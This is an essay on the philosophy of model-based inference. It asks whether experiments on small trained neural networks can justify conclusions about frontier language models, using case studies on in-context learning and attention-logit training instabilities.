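Wendy Parker (2009), in *Does matter really matter?*, suggests that computer simulation studies are themselves material experiments, but she offers a way to rescue Guala's distinction. (She is not the Parke who wrote about Lenski's bacteria.) As Winsberg reports her proposal, experimenters *aim* for relevant material similarities between object and target, while simulators aim for relevant formal ones. The engineer with the silicon computer isn't aiming for anything that depends on its silicon, so she is running a simulation. Galileo was aiming for the same causes in his ship as in his target, so he was running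 an experiment, even if the causes turned out to differ.

Winsberg rejects the repair because he thinks formal similarity holds only between models. On that view, to aim for formal similarity is to hope that a good model of the object will resemble a good model of the target. The physicist with the tank hopes for this too, since she wants the flow in the tank to behave like the gas near a black hole. She uses a fluid because she thinks a fluid is likely to behave that way. The two physicists therefore have the same aim but different reasons for expecting to achieve it, and Winsberg himself distinguishes experiment from simulation by those reasons.

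He goes too far in saying that it is wrong to describe experimenters as aiming for material similarity, since people can aim at a means as well as an end. An economist who recruits traders instead of programming them is trying to include the right causes in her experiment. But her aim hardly affects the strength of the inference. If she tries to include those causes and fails, her result is no better as evidence than if she had never tried.

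### Two reasons to trust an inference

Even without the definitions, Guala's proposal gives two reasons to trust an inference from an object to a target. The object may share the target's causes, so the researcher can rely on them without describing them. Or the researcher may know the target well enough to reproduce the relevant relations in another material. Guala assigned the first reason to experiments and the second to simulations, so any study without shared causes counts as a simulation and requires that knowledge of the target.

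Durán argues that some research has neither material nor formal similarity to its target. His example is Becquerel's work on the electrical effects of light, which used silver plates in dilute acid and which nobody could explain until Einstein. On Durán's reading of Guala, this work was not an experiment, because the phenomenon is not made of silver and acid, and it was not a simulation, because Becquerel had no theory on which to base one. The example is unconvincing because Becquerel was studying the effect that needed explaining, so his object was also his target. But Guala's account still allows a study with neither shared causes nor enough knowledge of the target to simulate it.

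Work on small neural networks could easily be like this. Suppose a researcher trains a transformer on modular addition to learn about frontier models, but its behaviour turns out to have different causes from those at work when a large model trains on text. Guala would call her network a simulation of the frontier model. But she trained it because she didn't know how frontier models behave, so she couldn't have built it from that knowledge. She would then have neither shared causes nor such knowledge to justify the inference, and could be worse off than the theorist with a deep linear network, who can at least list her assumptions and ask which hold for real networks. To rely on shared causes, the researcher has to say what they are, and she can't point to the chips, because the network would work as well on gallium arsenide as on silicon.

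## What the "stuff" of a trained network could be

At least six ingredients of a trained network might count as its stuff: its chips, its code, its architecture, its training objective and optimizer, its training data, and its final parameters. A researcher can apply Winsberg's substitution test to each by swapping it while keeping the others fixed. If the behaviour she is studying doesn't change, sharing that ingredient with a frontier model cannot support her inference from the small network to the frontier model. If the behaviour does change, the two networks need to match in that ingredient, or she needs to know what difference the mismatch makes.

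The answer may vary between behaviours, so it helps to follow one. Researchers have made many such swaps for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new task from examples in the input while the parameters stay fixed. For instance, someone might tell a language model that "blick" means red and "dax" means green, then ask what colour a dax leaf is. The ability attracted wide attention with GPT-3, a large transformer from 2020, because nobody had designed its architecture or training objective to produce it.

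### Chips and code

Like the chips, the code fails this test, provided the old and new programs carry out the same operations. If one of them has a bug or rounds much more coarsely than the other, it no longer specifies quite the same network.

The chips would matter a great deal for other questions, such as how much heat a frontier model gives off. To study that, a small network on the same chips might be a good choice, and its architecture would matter mainly through its effect on the chips' workload.

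### Architecture and data

GPT-3 appeared while transformers were replacing recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time and carry a running summary forward. So it was unclear whether in-context learning came from the new architecture or from something about the training text. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) tested both possibilities on networks with fewer than a million parameters.

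The training data came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. Each training sequence had eight images, each followed by a numerical label, and then a ninth image whose label the network had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either memorise the labels in its weights or look back through the sequence for a matching character and copy its label.

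Looking back works only if the character has already appeared. In what Chan and colleagues call "bursty" sequences, it and one other character had each appeared three times, so the network could not find the right label just by picking the most common one. They drew the characters in the remaining sequences at random. Ordinary language is bursty too, since a surname that is rare in English may occur ten times on one page.

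To test the network, Chan and colleagues took two characters it had never seen, labelled them 0 and 1 at random, showed it four examples of each, and asked for the label of another drawing of one of them. A network that ignored the examples would be right half the time.

A 12-layer transformer with 831,479 parameters learned in context only when its training data contained both bursty sequences and a large number of characters. With 90 per cent of the sequences bursty, its accuracy on the test rose as the number of characters went from 100 to 1,600, and rose again when the researchers made 12,800 by rotating and flipping the images. As it improved, it became worse at recalling labels from memory. It kept both abilities only when some characters were much more common than others, with frequencies that followed Zipf's law,

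p(x) ∝ 1/x^α,

where x is a character's rank and α is about 1. The second most common character then appears half as often as the first, and the third a third as often. Words in many natural languages follow roughly the same pattern. With a much steeper skew the transformer stopped learning in context, so a long tail of rare items helps only up to a point.

Chan and colleagues then kept the data fixed and replaced the transformer with recurrent networks, both plain ones and a more elaborate kind called the LSTM. They matched the number of layers exactly and the number of parameters roughly (627,959 for the 12-layer LSTM). They trained each network 15 times with different learning-rate settings, and no recurrent network did better than chance. Changing either the data or the architecture could remove the ability, so both were relevant by the substitution test.

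*Is attention required for ICL?* (Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2023) later qualified the finding about architecture by repeating the image experiment with thirteen architectures and 1,512 training runs. In their best runs, twelve of the thirteen architectures learned in context, including three kinds of recurrent network. On average the recurrent networks still failed, and Lee and colleagues attributed the few successes to luck with the training settings. RetNet, a recent alternative to the transformer, succeeded in only 2 of 108 runs when all the sequences were bursty. Architecture therefore seems to affect how reliably in-context learning appears more than whether it can appear.

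The same experiments show that the test's result for one ingredient can depend on the others. When none of the sequences were bursty, no architecture learned in context, so swapping one for another made no difference. When half were bursty, networks built like Meta's Llama 2 strongly tended to learn in context and networks built like OpenAI's GPT-2 did not. Both designs are transformers that differ mainly in how they represent each item's position and in a function applied inside each layer. Lee and colleagues suspect that the way positions are represented explains the different results. So "transformer" may be too coarse a description of what the object and target have to share, which is Parke's problem about how finely to read "the same kind of stuff".

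Results also vary with the task. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), MLP-Mixer, an architecture without attention, beat transformers on the hardest of a set of linear problems but did worse at predicting cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to local rules. Changing the architecture made little difference in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025), where two simpler kinds of network generalised in much the same way as transformers after seeing 39 examples of a mathematical function. These networks could only take inputs of a fixed length, so the paper does not strictly call this in-context learning.

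The evidence about data is more consistent. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) cites several studies in which the ability depended on the diversity and scale of the training data. Even data from an earlier stage of training can matter. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, some transformers first learned to predict strings of nested brackets or the output of cellular automata. With all four random seeds, they then learned to repeat sequences from their input sooner than transformers without this preparation.

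### Objective and optimizer

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that the training objective guarantees a kind of in-context learning whatever the architecture. The expected loss on a text is a sum over positions,

E[loss] = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_L, with c_ℓ ≥ h_ℓ,

where c_ℓ is the network's average loss on token number ℓ, and h_ℓ is the uncertainty about that token that remains for someone who knows the true statistics of the text and has read every earlier token. Suppose these statistics are the same wherever one starts reading. Then h_ℓ cannot rise along the text, because having read more never makes the next token harder to predict on average. A network that reaches the lowest possible loss has c_ℓ = h_ℓ everywhere, so its predictions must get better, or at least no worse, as it reads on.

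Suppose half the training texts contain only the letter *a* and half only *b*. There is one bit of uncertainty before the first letter and none after it. Any network, transformer or not, that predicts these texts perfectly from the second letter onwards must be using the first. Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on artificial sequences with more complicated statistics, and the loss at each position converged on the curve they had calculated.

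This need not contradict Chan and colleagues, because the two papers mean different things by in-context learning. Riechers and colleagues mean that a model's loss falls as it reads further into a text like those it was trained on, and they leave open how well any architecture handles other texts. Chan and colleagues tested models on unfamiliar characters with newly assigned labels. On their training task, a model could get the same answer by remembering a label or by copying it from the sequence, so the objective did not favour either. When Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment, every run got nearly all its training examples right, including the many runs that never learned in context.

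There is less evidence about the optimizer, the rule that turns the slope of the loss into changes in the parameters. The lucky runs of the recurrent networks suggest that its settings matter. So does the modular-addition network, whose accuracy jumped while the pressure towards small weights was removing what it had memorised. A cleaner test would train the same network on the same data twice, once with plain gradient descent and once with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter.

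### Learned parameters

Chan and colleagues noticed that some of their transformers first learned in context, then shifted towards memory as training went on. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues reproduced this in a two-layer network in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025). Each sequence had two labelled images of characters and a third image to label, which always showed the same character as one of the first two.

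To find out which strategy the network was using, Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels. If character X had carried label 1 in training and Y label 2, they showed the network X with 2 and Y with 1, then tested it on X. A network that copies from the sequence outputs 2, and one that relies on what it learned in training outputs 1. The network output 2 early in training and 1 later. Even then, it could produce the remembered label only if that label appeared somewhere in the sequence. Singh and colleagues call this hybrid strategy "context-constrained in-weights learning".

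They traced the change to the attention heads, the parts of each layer that select which earlier items to draw on. While the network learned in context, heads in its first layer attached information about each image to the label after it. Heads in the second layer used this information to find the label whose image matched the final one, and copied it. Later, the first-layer heads drew only on the current item. The second layer still copied a label, but chose the one that had been paired with the character in training.

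Singh and colleagues confirmed this by swapping parameters between copies of the network saved at different points in training. Giving earlier copies the second half of the final network hardly changed their behaviour, except in copies from the very start of training. When they kept the first half as it was at a given point, the behaviour stopped changing from then on. The architecture, data and optimizer were the same throughout, so the differences in behaviour came from the parameters alone.

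The shared second layer also explains why in-context learning appeared at all, even though it later disappeared. A new network learned very slowly from data on which only in-context learning worked, but it learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer of a network that had already switched to the hybrid strategy. The two strategies compete for the first layer, but learning either one helps form the second layer that both use. If the network had fully learned the hybrid strategy before it was trained on data on which both strategies worked, in-context learning never appeared.

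Singh and colleagues also wrote a small mathematical model of this process, in which gradient descent adjusts four vectors *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* to reduce the loss

L = (‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) × ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖².

The starred vectors are the correct values, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next. The first bracket represents in-context learning, and the second factor represents the hybrid. Both strategies need *b* and *c*, which represent the shared second layer. The last term penalises the model for keeping both *a* and *d*, because the two strategies cannot both use the first layer. With μ above zero, only the hybrid can reach the lowest loss. But *d* has 160 entries and *a* only 20, so *a* forms sooner and then fades.

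If μ is zero, in-context learning is just as good in the end and should persist. Singh and colleagues thought the transformer's in-context strategy might be at a disadvantage because it had to match two different drawings of a character. They got the idea for a test from the equations, which include neither attention nor images. When they made the drawings identical, in-context learning persisted. It also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer trained on longer sequences.

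Of the candidates, the learned parameters are the most directly responsible for what a network does, but they are also the one a small network cannot share with a frontier model, because it has far too few of them. At most, the two can share patterns among their parameters, such as attention heads that find an earlier match for the current token and copy what followed it. Whether training produces the same patterns at a much larger scale is a separate question.

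### When the target is itself a computation

Architecture poses a difficulty that Morgan and Guala did not face with markets. When the target is a computation, running the same kind of computation seems to produce another example of it. A program that simulates a pocket calculator really does add, whereas a program that simulates a storm does not get anything wet. In *Models, simulations, instantiations, and evidence*, Pennock (2007) uses cases from digital evolution to ask how a simulation of something differs from another instance of it. Philosophers have also asked whether networks represent the things that scientists study with them, as in *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026). No published work seems to apply Morgan's or Guala's argument to one network standing in for another. This report applies it, and critics have not yet tested the result.

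The best case that a small transformer shares the stuff of a frontier model starts from the causes at work in each. David Chalmers argues in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* that a computation can specify a pattern of causal organisation, and that the physical states of a machine running the computation cause one another in that pattern. Two machines that run transformers would then share causes even if they were made of different semiconductors. Guala required the same causes to be at work in object and target. The tank of water failed this test as a stand-in for light, but the small transformer appears to pass it.

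In *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, Harnad (2012) objects to Chalmers that a computational simulation of a furnace cannot heat a real house, and he thinks a simulation of a mind similarly lacks what matters. Whatever the objection shows about minds, it has little force here because, unlike heating, turning a text into probabilities for the next token is a computation.

An experiment on a small trained network also leaves less room for error than an ordinary simulation. A meteorologist's equations are a theory of storms, and that theory may be wrong. The equations that define a transformer are instructions for building one, so an experimenter who follows them cannot have the wrong theory of attention. She can still be wrong about what else the frontier model contains, or about what training does to it.

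One can object that this is only formal similarity. The two networks share a specification, which a roomful of clerks doing the arithmetic by hand could also satisfy. Guala could call the similarity between water and light merely formal because different forces underlie the equation they share. Only the chips underlie the equations of two transformers, and the substitution test has already ruled them out. If nothing is left for "material" to refer to, Morgan's claim that shared material strengthens an inference cannot favour the small network.

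Whether two networks perform "the same computation" also depends on how finely one describes it. Recurrent networks and transformers count as the same if both are described only as functions from texts to probabilities. The designs of Llama 2 and GPT-2 count as the same if both are described as transformers, although they behaved differently on half-bursty data. If the description includes the value of every parameter, a frontier model matches only its exact copies. People choose the level of description, and Winsberg made the same complaint about formal similarity between a tank and a black hole. Parke agrees with him that it is hard even to make sense of the distinction between material and formal correspondence.

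Singh and colleagues' four vectors are hard to classify as either an abstract mathematical model or a small trained network. They look like a mathematical model, but the researchers obtained the results by running gradient descent on a computer, so the model has learned parameters and a training rule much like a network's. A deep linear network is just as hard to classify. Theorists analyze it on paper as a mathematical model, but anyone who trains one has a small trained network with a very restricted architecture.

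The second argument seems right that the words "material" and "formal" don't separate the experimenter's transformer from the theorist's equations. But Singh and colleagues wrote both strategies, and the competition between them, into their equation, while Chan and colleagues did not write in-context learning into their transformer. That difference may give experiments an advantage, but the advantage would not come from shared stuff. *The epistemic superiority of experiment to simulation* (2018) reaches a similar position by a different argument, defending the superiority of experiments over computer simulations but denying that it comes from material similarity.

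### What small and large networks have in common in 2026

Both arguments assume that the small network and the frontier model run the same kind of computation, which is only partly true for current models. Mistral Large 3 is a convenient example because anyone can download its parameters. NVIDIA's developer page *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* (2025) classes it as a transformer with a mixture-of-experts design. In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through the same block of units after each attention step. A mixture-of-experts layer has many such blocks, called experts, and selects a few of them for each token. Mistral (2025) reports that the model has 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion, or about 6 per cent, are active at a time.

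| | Transformer of Chan and colleagues | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|
| General architecture | Transformer | Transformer |
| Blocks between attention steps | The same block for every item | A few experts for each token |
| Parameters | 831,479 | 675 billion (41 billion active) |
| Length of input | 17 items | Up to 256,000 tokens |
| Kind of input | Drawings of characters, with labels | Text and images |
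| Training | Predict the last label | Pre-training, then post-training |
| Training data | Public | Undisclosed |

The large model has roughly 800,000 times as many parameters. The two-layer network of Singh and colleagues differs from it even more, because it consists only of attention and lacks the feedforward blocks that experts would replace. Neither study trained its networks to predict ordinary text, and Chan and colleagues asked how their results might differ with such training.

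Newer models have moved further in the same direction. Mistral Small 4 has 128 experts, 4 of which are active for each token, and lets users adjust how much it reasons before answering. Mistral Large 4, which replaces Large 3, combines reasoning with ordinary instruction-following and, according to Mistral, accepts up to a million tokens of input.

Researchers can remove some of these differences without a large budget. For example, they can give a network with a million parameters a few experts per layer and check whether it still learns in context. Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for good outputs, is harder to reproduce in a small network. It reinforces correct answers that the model already sometimes produces, and a tiny network may never produce one on a difficult task.

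Outsiders often don't know what training data they would have to reproduce. Mistral says it trained Large 3 on 3,000 of NVIDIA's H200 chips, but the European Open Source AI Index, which records how open such models are, found no training code and no information about the data for either stage of training. The company has thus disclosed its hardware, which makes no difference to in-context learning, but not its data, which made the most consistent difference in the experiments. Companies with closed models usually withhold the parameters as well. A researcher outside these companies can reasonably assume that a frontier model's pre-training text is bursty, since ordinary language is, but she has much less information for imitating its post-training.

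## Relevant similarity: Parker's reply

In the 2009 paper in which she repaired Guala's distinction, Wendy Parker also argued that researchers need to match only the features on which the research question depends. If Parker is right, the differences between a small network and a model like Mistral Large 3 would matter less. She thought philosophers had made too much of materials, both in deciding what counts as an experiment and in judging what can be inferred from one.

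### Two definitions and two claims

Parker defines a simulation as a time-ordered sequence of states that represents another such sequence. For example, a computer goes through such a sequence when it calculates the positions of the planets day by day. She defines an experiment as an activity in which someone intervenes on a system to see whether and how its properties change. Because a simulation is a representation and an experiment is an activity, a single study can involve both.

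Parker first claims that a computer simulation study, which includes writing and testing the program as well as running it, is a material experiment. The experimenter intervenes on "a programmed digital computer", a phrase Beisbart (2017) quotes in *Are computer simulations experiments?*. This doesn't yet answer Morgan, who asks for the *same* material in object and target, not just something physical.

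Parker's second claim does answer her. Parker holds that an inference about a target depends on relevant similarities, which need not be material. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the supporting example that a simulation based on the best models of celestial dynamics will represent the orbits of the solar system better than any experiment. Suppose an astronomer wants to know where Mars will be in ten years. She could roll balls of rock and iron around a laboratory, but friction and the earth's pull would swamp the gravity between them. A computer running the simulation contains no planetary material, but the numbers in it change as the positions of the planets do.

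### Whether anyone observes the hardware

Beisbart rejects the first claim. To experiment on a system, he says, a person must intervene on it and observe that same system, and do both mainly to learn how it reacts. He argues that people who run simulations don't usually observe the computer. Suppose a printout gives the surface temperature of a simulated star as "1.2" in some unit. The scientist has learned something about her model of the star, but she couldn't say which of the computer's circuits were in which state.

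We say that someone who reads a thermometer's printout observes the temperature of the room, even though the printout is also just ink on paper. Beisbart argues that simulation differs because the thermometer's reader knows how to interpret the figures in terms of what caused them, while most people who run simulations have no idea how the hardware produced theirs. Some send their program to a network that assigns it to any free machine, and never find out which one ran it. He accepts that a person who knows the hardware well, or who runs a program to test it, may be experimenting on the computer, but he denies that every simulation includes such an experiment.

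Barberousse, Franceschelli and Imbert (2009), in *Computer simulations as experiments*, also deny that the physical machine explains why a simulation is informative. They instead explain this by the "semantic levels" of the computation, that is, by what its states mean. Beisbart quotes their view that scientists observe the running computer as a "symbolic system", not as a physical one.

These objections have less force against experiments on trained networks. When a researcher prints a small transformer's loss every thousand steps, the figure describes the transformer itself, not something it represents. She may not know which chips ran the job, but she changed the network's training and observed the same network. That seems to meet Beisbart's conditions if a running network counts as a real system, which he also requires. It presumably does, since it consists of chip states, described as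 weights and activations instead of voltages.

So the first claim is easier to defend for a small transformer than for a simulated star, but little follows from it about frontier models. Beisbart doesn't count the inference to a different kind of system as part of an experiment. The researcher draws it afterwards and has to justify it separately. Parker's second claim is about what could justify that inference, and a 2023 study provides a good test.

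### Attention logits that grow too large

Teams that trained large transformers had reported failures that did not occur when they trained smaller ones with the same settings. One of these failures begins in the attention heads. For each token, a head computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value, by multiplying the network's current representation of the token by learned matrices. It then compares the query of token *i* with the key of token *j* to get an attention logit,

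z_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d,

where *d* is the length of the lists. A function called softmax turns the logits for token *i* into positive weights that add up to 1, each proportional to e raised to the power of the logit. The head outputs the average of the values, using these weights.

If a token has two others to attend to, with logits of 2 and 1, the weights are about 0.73 and 0.27. If training then makes every query and key ten times as large, the logits become 200 and 100, and the head takes practically everything from the first token. Small changes to the queries and keys no longer affect its output, so the slope of the loss gives almost no indication of how to correct them.

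Dehghani and colleagues saw this growth while training a 22-billion-parameter image model. They dealt with it by rescaling every query and key to a standard size before the head multiplies them, a step called qk-layernorm.

### Raising the learning rate

In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on web text, in sizes from a few million parameters upwards, to study such failures without a large budget. Copying the settings of a large run would not have helped, because a small network trains smoothly at those settings whether or not the large one will fail. Its success therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

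Instead they tried seven learning rates, from 0.0003 to 0.3, for each network size. At high rates, the attention logits of small networks also grew until training failed. They saw this in two networks whose sizes differed about a thousandfold. Larger networks failed at lower rates, which explains why large models became unstable at settings that were harmless for small ones. With qk-layernorm, even a 1.2-billion-parameter network trained successfully at a rate of 0.3.

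They summarised each size of network by its sensitivity to the learning rate,

E_η[min(ℓ(η), ℓ₀) − ℓ\*],

where ℓ(η) is the final loss at learning rate η, ℓ₀ is the loss before training, ℓ\* is the best final loss at any of the rates, and the average is over the rates tried. A network that trained equally well at every rate would score zero. Sensitivity rose with size even with qk-layernorm, and it rose faster when the researchers added layers than when they made the layers wider.

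They reproduced a second failure in the same way. A language model's last layer gives every possible next token a score y_i, and the token's probability is e^(y_i)/Z, where Z is the sum of e^(y_j) over all tokens. Adding the same amount to every score changes no probability, so the ordinary loss doesn't stop the scores from drifting. In a network with 2.4 million parameters and a learning rate of 0.1, the scores became very negative late in training. The developers of PaLM, a large language model, had addressed this problem by adding a small penalty proportional to (log Z)², and the penalty also worked in the small network.

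Raising the learning rate made the small network's training procedure less like the large model's, but it made the network a much better stand-in for studying this instability, because its logits now grew as a large model's do. This supports Parker's view that relevant similarity matters more than the amount of similarity.

The resemblance might have been superficial, since different causes can make training fail. Wortsman and colleagues had three reasons to think the cause was the same. The remedy devised for the large model also worked on the small ones. The logits grew because the queries and keys became larger, not better aligned. And the growth still occurred when the researchers replaced softmax with a function that treats each logit separately, so softmax was not responsible. They hypothesized that the logits grow so easily because each is a product of two quantities that training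 can enlarge.

The experiments give less support to Parker's view that the similarity need not be material. All the networks were transformers trained by much the same method on ordinary text, so a defender of Morgan can say that the researchers kept the same stuff and changed only a setting, the learning rate. That is a fair reply, but the learning rate is part of the training procedure, so the defender has to give up the idea that sharing more of the procedure always makes an inference stronger.

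### Predicting a failure in a larger network

Wortsman and colleagues then used the small networks to predict whether a larger one would fail. They recorded each network's largest attention logit at step 2,000 and noticed that every run with a logit above about 10,000 had failed. For each learning rate, they fitted a curve relating the largest logit to network size. At a rate of 0.01 and without qk-layernorm, the curve implied that the logit would pass 10,000 at the next size up, 4.8 billion parameters. They trained that network and it failed, with a largest logit close to the predicted value. This was a real test of the prediction, although the network was much smaller than the largest models of the time.

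The threshold of 10,000 came from runs that had already failed, so the team asked whether they could have found it in a single small network. They rescaled the queries and keys of a 10-million-parameter network so that its largest logit was close to a value they chose. The loss began to rise when that logit reached about 1,000. At 10,000, the loss was higher than that of a model without attention, which predicts each token from the previous one alone.

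They also looked for a problem that large-scale teams had not yet documented. Their optimizer, a version of Adam, divides a running average of the slope by the slope's typical size plus a tiny constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, which prevents division by zero. For a steady slope *g*, the update is proportional to g/(|g| + ε). The size of this ratio is nearly 1 when |g| is much larger than ε, but only one half when the two are equal. Slopes shrank as the networks and learning rates grew, and the trend suggested they would soon be as small as ε. In a network with 4.8 billion parameters and a learning rate of 0.3, reducing ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss.

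### Kimi K2

Two years later, the developers of Kimi K2, a much larger model, ran into growing attention logits. The model has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. According to the technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), they trained it with Muon, a newer optimizer that lets a model learn more from the same amount of text than the usual version of Adam does. They found that attention logits exploded more often with Muon. In a trial run of a model with 53 billion parameters, the largest logit soon passed 1,000.

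Their smaller models had shown little sign of the explosion. Su Jianlin (苏剑林, 2025), who worked on the problem, writes in *QK-Clip* that small models rarely show it. In an earlier 16-billion-parameter model trained with Muon, the largest logit peaked at about 120 and then fell by itself.

The developers couldn't use qk-layernorm, even though it had worked at every size Wortsman and colleagues tried. K2 saves memory with a design called multi-head latent attention, which never fully reconstructs the keys while the model is generating text, so there are no complete keys to rescale. Instead they devised QK-Clip, which acts on the matrices that produce the queries and keys. After each training step it finds the largest logit S in every head. If S is above a threshold τ, it multiplies both matrices by √(τ/S). With τ = 100 and S = 400, for example, each matrix shrinks by half, and the same input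 now gives a logit of 100. (K2's keys have a part that all the heads share, which QK-Clip leaves alone, so the full procedure is slightly more complicated.)

Su Jianlin reports that heads began to exceed the threshold after about 7,000 of K2's roughly 220,000 training steps. After 70,000 steps, all of them had dropped below it without further clipping. K2 finished training on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in its loss. This doesn't prove that K2 would have failed without QK-Clip, because the unclipped trial model was only about a twentieth of K2's size. Wortsman and colleagues had studied gradual failures rather than sudden jumps, so they anticipated the growth in the logits better than all the effects K2's developers feared from that growth.

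The 2023 diagnosis therefore carried over better than the remedy. Large queries and keys were still the problem with a new optimizer and a different form of attention, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes logit growth under Muon in a later model, whose developers also used QK-Clip. But whether qk-layernorm can be applied depends on how a model handles its keys, and K2 handled them differently from the small transformers. A small network can thus be relevantly similar to a large model for diagnosing a problem but not for choosing a fix.

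According to Su Jianlin, the team also tried lowering the learning rate for the query and key matrices alone, and this did not solve the problem. Raising the rate in a small network can produce large queries and keys, but it doesn't follow that they grow large in a large model because its rate is too high.

### Knowing what is relevant in advance

Critics can object that Parker's advice is empty, because researchers learn which similarities were relevant only after checking the target. Wortsman and colleagues knew to reproduce growing logits because other teams had already seen them in large models. A researcher studying a behaviour that no one has yet seen in a frontier model has no such observations to work from, so she can't know in advance which features to match.

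The objection is partly right. K2's developers could perhaps have provoked the explosion in a small model by training it with Muon at a very high learning rate, but that is easy to suggest in hindsight. The 2025 paper *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* shows how little they might have learned from an ordinary small run. Its measurements of the largest logit ruled out an explosion as the explanation of Muon's effects, but only for the model size and type of normalisation it used.

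It still isn't clear which feature matters, but uncontrolled growth of the logits during training may be a better warning sign than their size alone. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a largest logit of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished model that works well, although one might expect trouble to start somewhere above 1,000. In a few of the model's heads, constant terms added to the queries and keys produce these high values. Wortsman and colleagues left such constants out of their transformers. Further training of Qwen left the maximum within 1 per cent of where it was.

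Still, researchers can collect evidence about relevance before they have a large model to check. Forcing up the logits of a 10-million-parameter network showed that large logits do harm by themselves, apart from anything else that changes as a network grows. *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) describes a similar test on training that had become unstable because the computer stored numbers with too few digits. The experimenters applied different remedies at the same moment in otherwise matched runs. Clipping the queries and keys restored healthy training in both runs, with final losses of 3.67 and 3.70. Adjusting only the softmax step failed in both, with losses of 6.45 and 8.07. There were only two runs per remedy, but the large difference suggests that the queries and keys are the place to intervene.

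The problem with ε answers the objection better, because no large-scale failure had prompted the team to look for it. They tracked a quantity across model sizes, knew from the optimizer's formula what value would cause trouble, and checked. This worked because they understood the formula. Where researchers understand less, Morgan's defender would advise them to copy as much of the large model as they can, in the hope of including whatever matters. The work on instabilities suggests that they should instead keep the architecture and general training method but vary the settings widely, since a faithful small copy would have trained smoothly and revealed nothing about the failure.

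Researchers also have to reconsider which similarities are relevant whenever the design changes. Kimi (2026) built K2's successor, the 2.8-trillion-parameter K3, on a new mechanism called Kimi Delta Attention. Before applying the lesson of K2 to K3, they need to ask whether K3's queries and keys can still grow together in the same way.

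## Background knowledge: Winsberg's reply

Parker's advice to match the relevant features leaves open how a researcher can justify believing that she has matched them. Winsberg rejected Guala's definitions of experiment and simulation, and proposed instead that the two differ in how researchers justify using the object they study as a stand-in for the target.

### Reasons for trusting a stand-in

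Winsberg calls an activity we already recognize as an investigation a simulation if its justification rests on trust in principles for building models of the target, and an experiment otherwise. The physicist with the tank argues that her fluids and the gas jets are the same kind of system in the relevant respects. Her colleague at the computer can't argue this and has to persuade people that she knows how to model a gas jet.

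According to Winsberg, trust in such a model can come from three sources. The first is theory, here the theory of fluids. The second is intuition about the particular system. For example, someone who simulates a river may assume that its flow stays close to a steady state, and the results will be only as good as that assumption. The third is a computational technique that has worked before. Programs for fluids often include "artificial viscosity", an extra stickiness that the real fluid lacks, and modellers trust it because it has helped such programs handle shock waves in the past.

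Experimenters need models too. The first physicist needs some model of her tank to know whether passing traffic will disturb it. But she uses that model to defend the internal validity of her study, whereas someone running a simulation uses a model of the target to defend external validity.

Because the criterion concerns the argument and not the facts, a failed experiment still counts as an experiment. Galileo's critic can think Galileo's argument is mistaken and still accept that dropping a weight on the ship was an experiment, because he knows what the argument was.

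### The solar system and the order of knowledge

Winsberg rejects Morgan's claim that experiments have greater epistemic power than simulations, and again uses the simulation of planetary orbits as his counterexample. He trusts that simulation more than almost any experiment he can imagine, because our ability to build such models from Newton's laws is "virtually unassailable". How much we should trust a study depends on the quality of the background knowledge and the skill with which researchers use it. To compare the two physicists' studies, we would have to ask how closely conditions in the tank resemble those in space, and how crude the program's approximations are.

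Winsberg does think that experiments come first in another sense. People don't rely on a principle for building models until someone has tested it against experiments and observations, so every simulation depends on knowledge that came from outside simulation. A simulation also can't ordinarily test the theory it is based on. It can show what the theory predicts, but someone then has to compare the prediction with the world. Winsberg denies that this makes experiments more powerful today. Even a crude experiment may once have been more reliable than any simulation, perhaps before Newton, but he thinks that time has long passed.

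He quotes the meteorologist George Platzman, who said at a symposium in Tokyo in 1960 that machines are suitable for modelling systems whose workings we understand fairly well, while physical experiments are very effective for systems we don't understand well. Platzman's point is close to the defence of Morgan that appeals to ignorance.

### Small networks under this criterion

Most studies of small networks count as experiments by Winsberg's criterion. When Chan and colleagues used small transformers to study why GPT-3 could learn in context, they relied on GPT-3 also being a transformer and on their training data having some of the statistical features of language. They didn't need a theory of how GPT-3 learns. A theorist who draws conclusions about frontier models from a deep linear network has to trust that her equations capture something about real training, so she is arguing as a simulator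 does, even if she never runs a program. Winsberg's criterion therefore separates the experimenter's transformer from the theorist's equations, which the terms "material" and "formal" did not do.

It doesn't show whether the appeal to a common kind is a good one. That appeal was badly misleading for choosing a learning rate until researchers had a theory to go with it.

### The best learning rate changes with width

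The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that developers choose before training. Trying several values on a very large model costs too much, so an obvious plan is to find the best value for a narrow network, which has few units in each layer, and copy it to a wide one.

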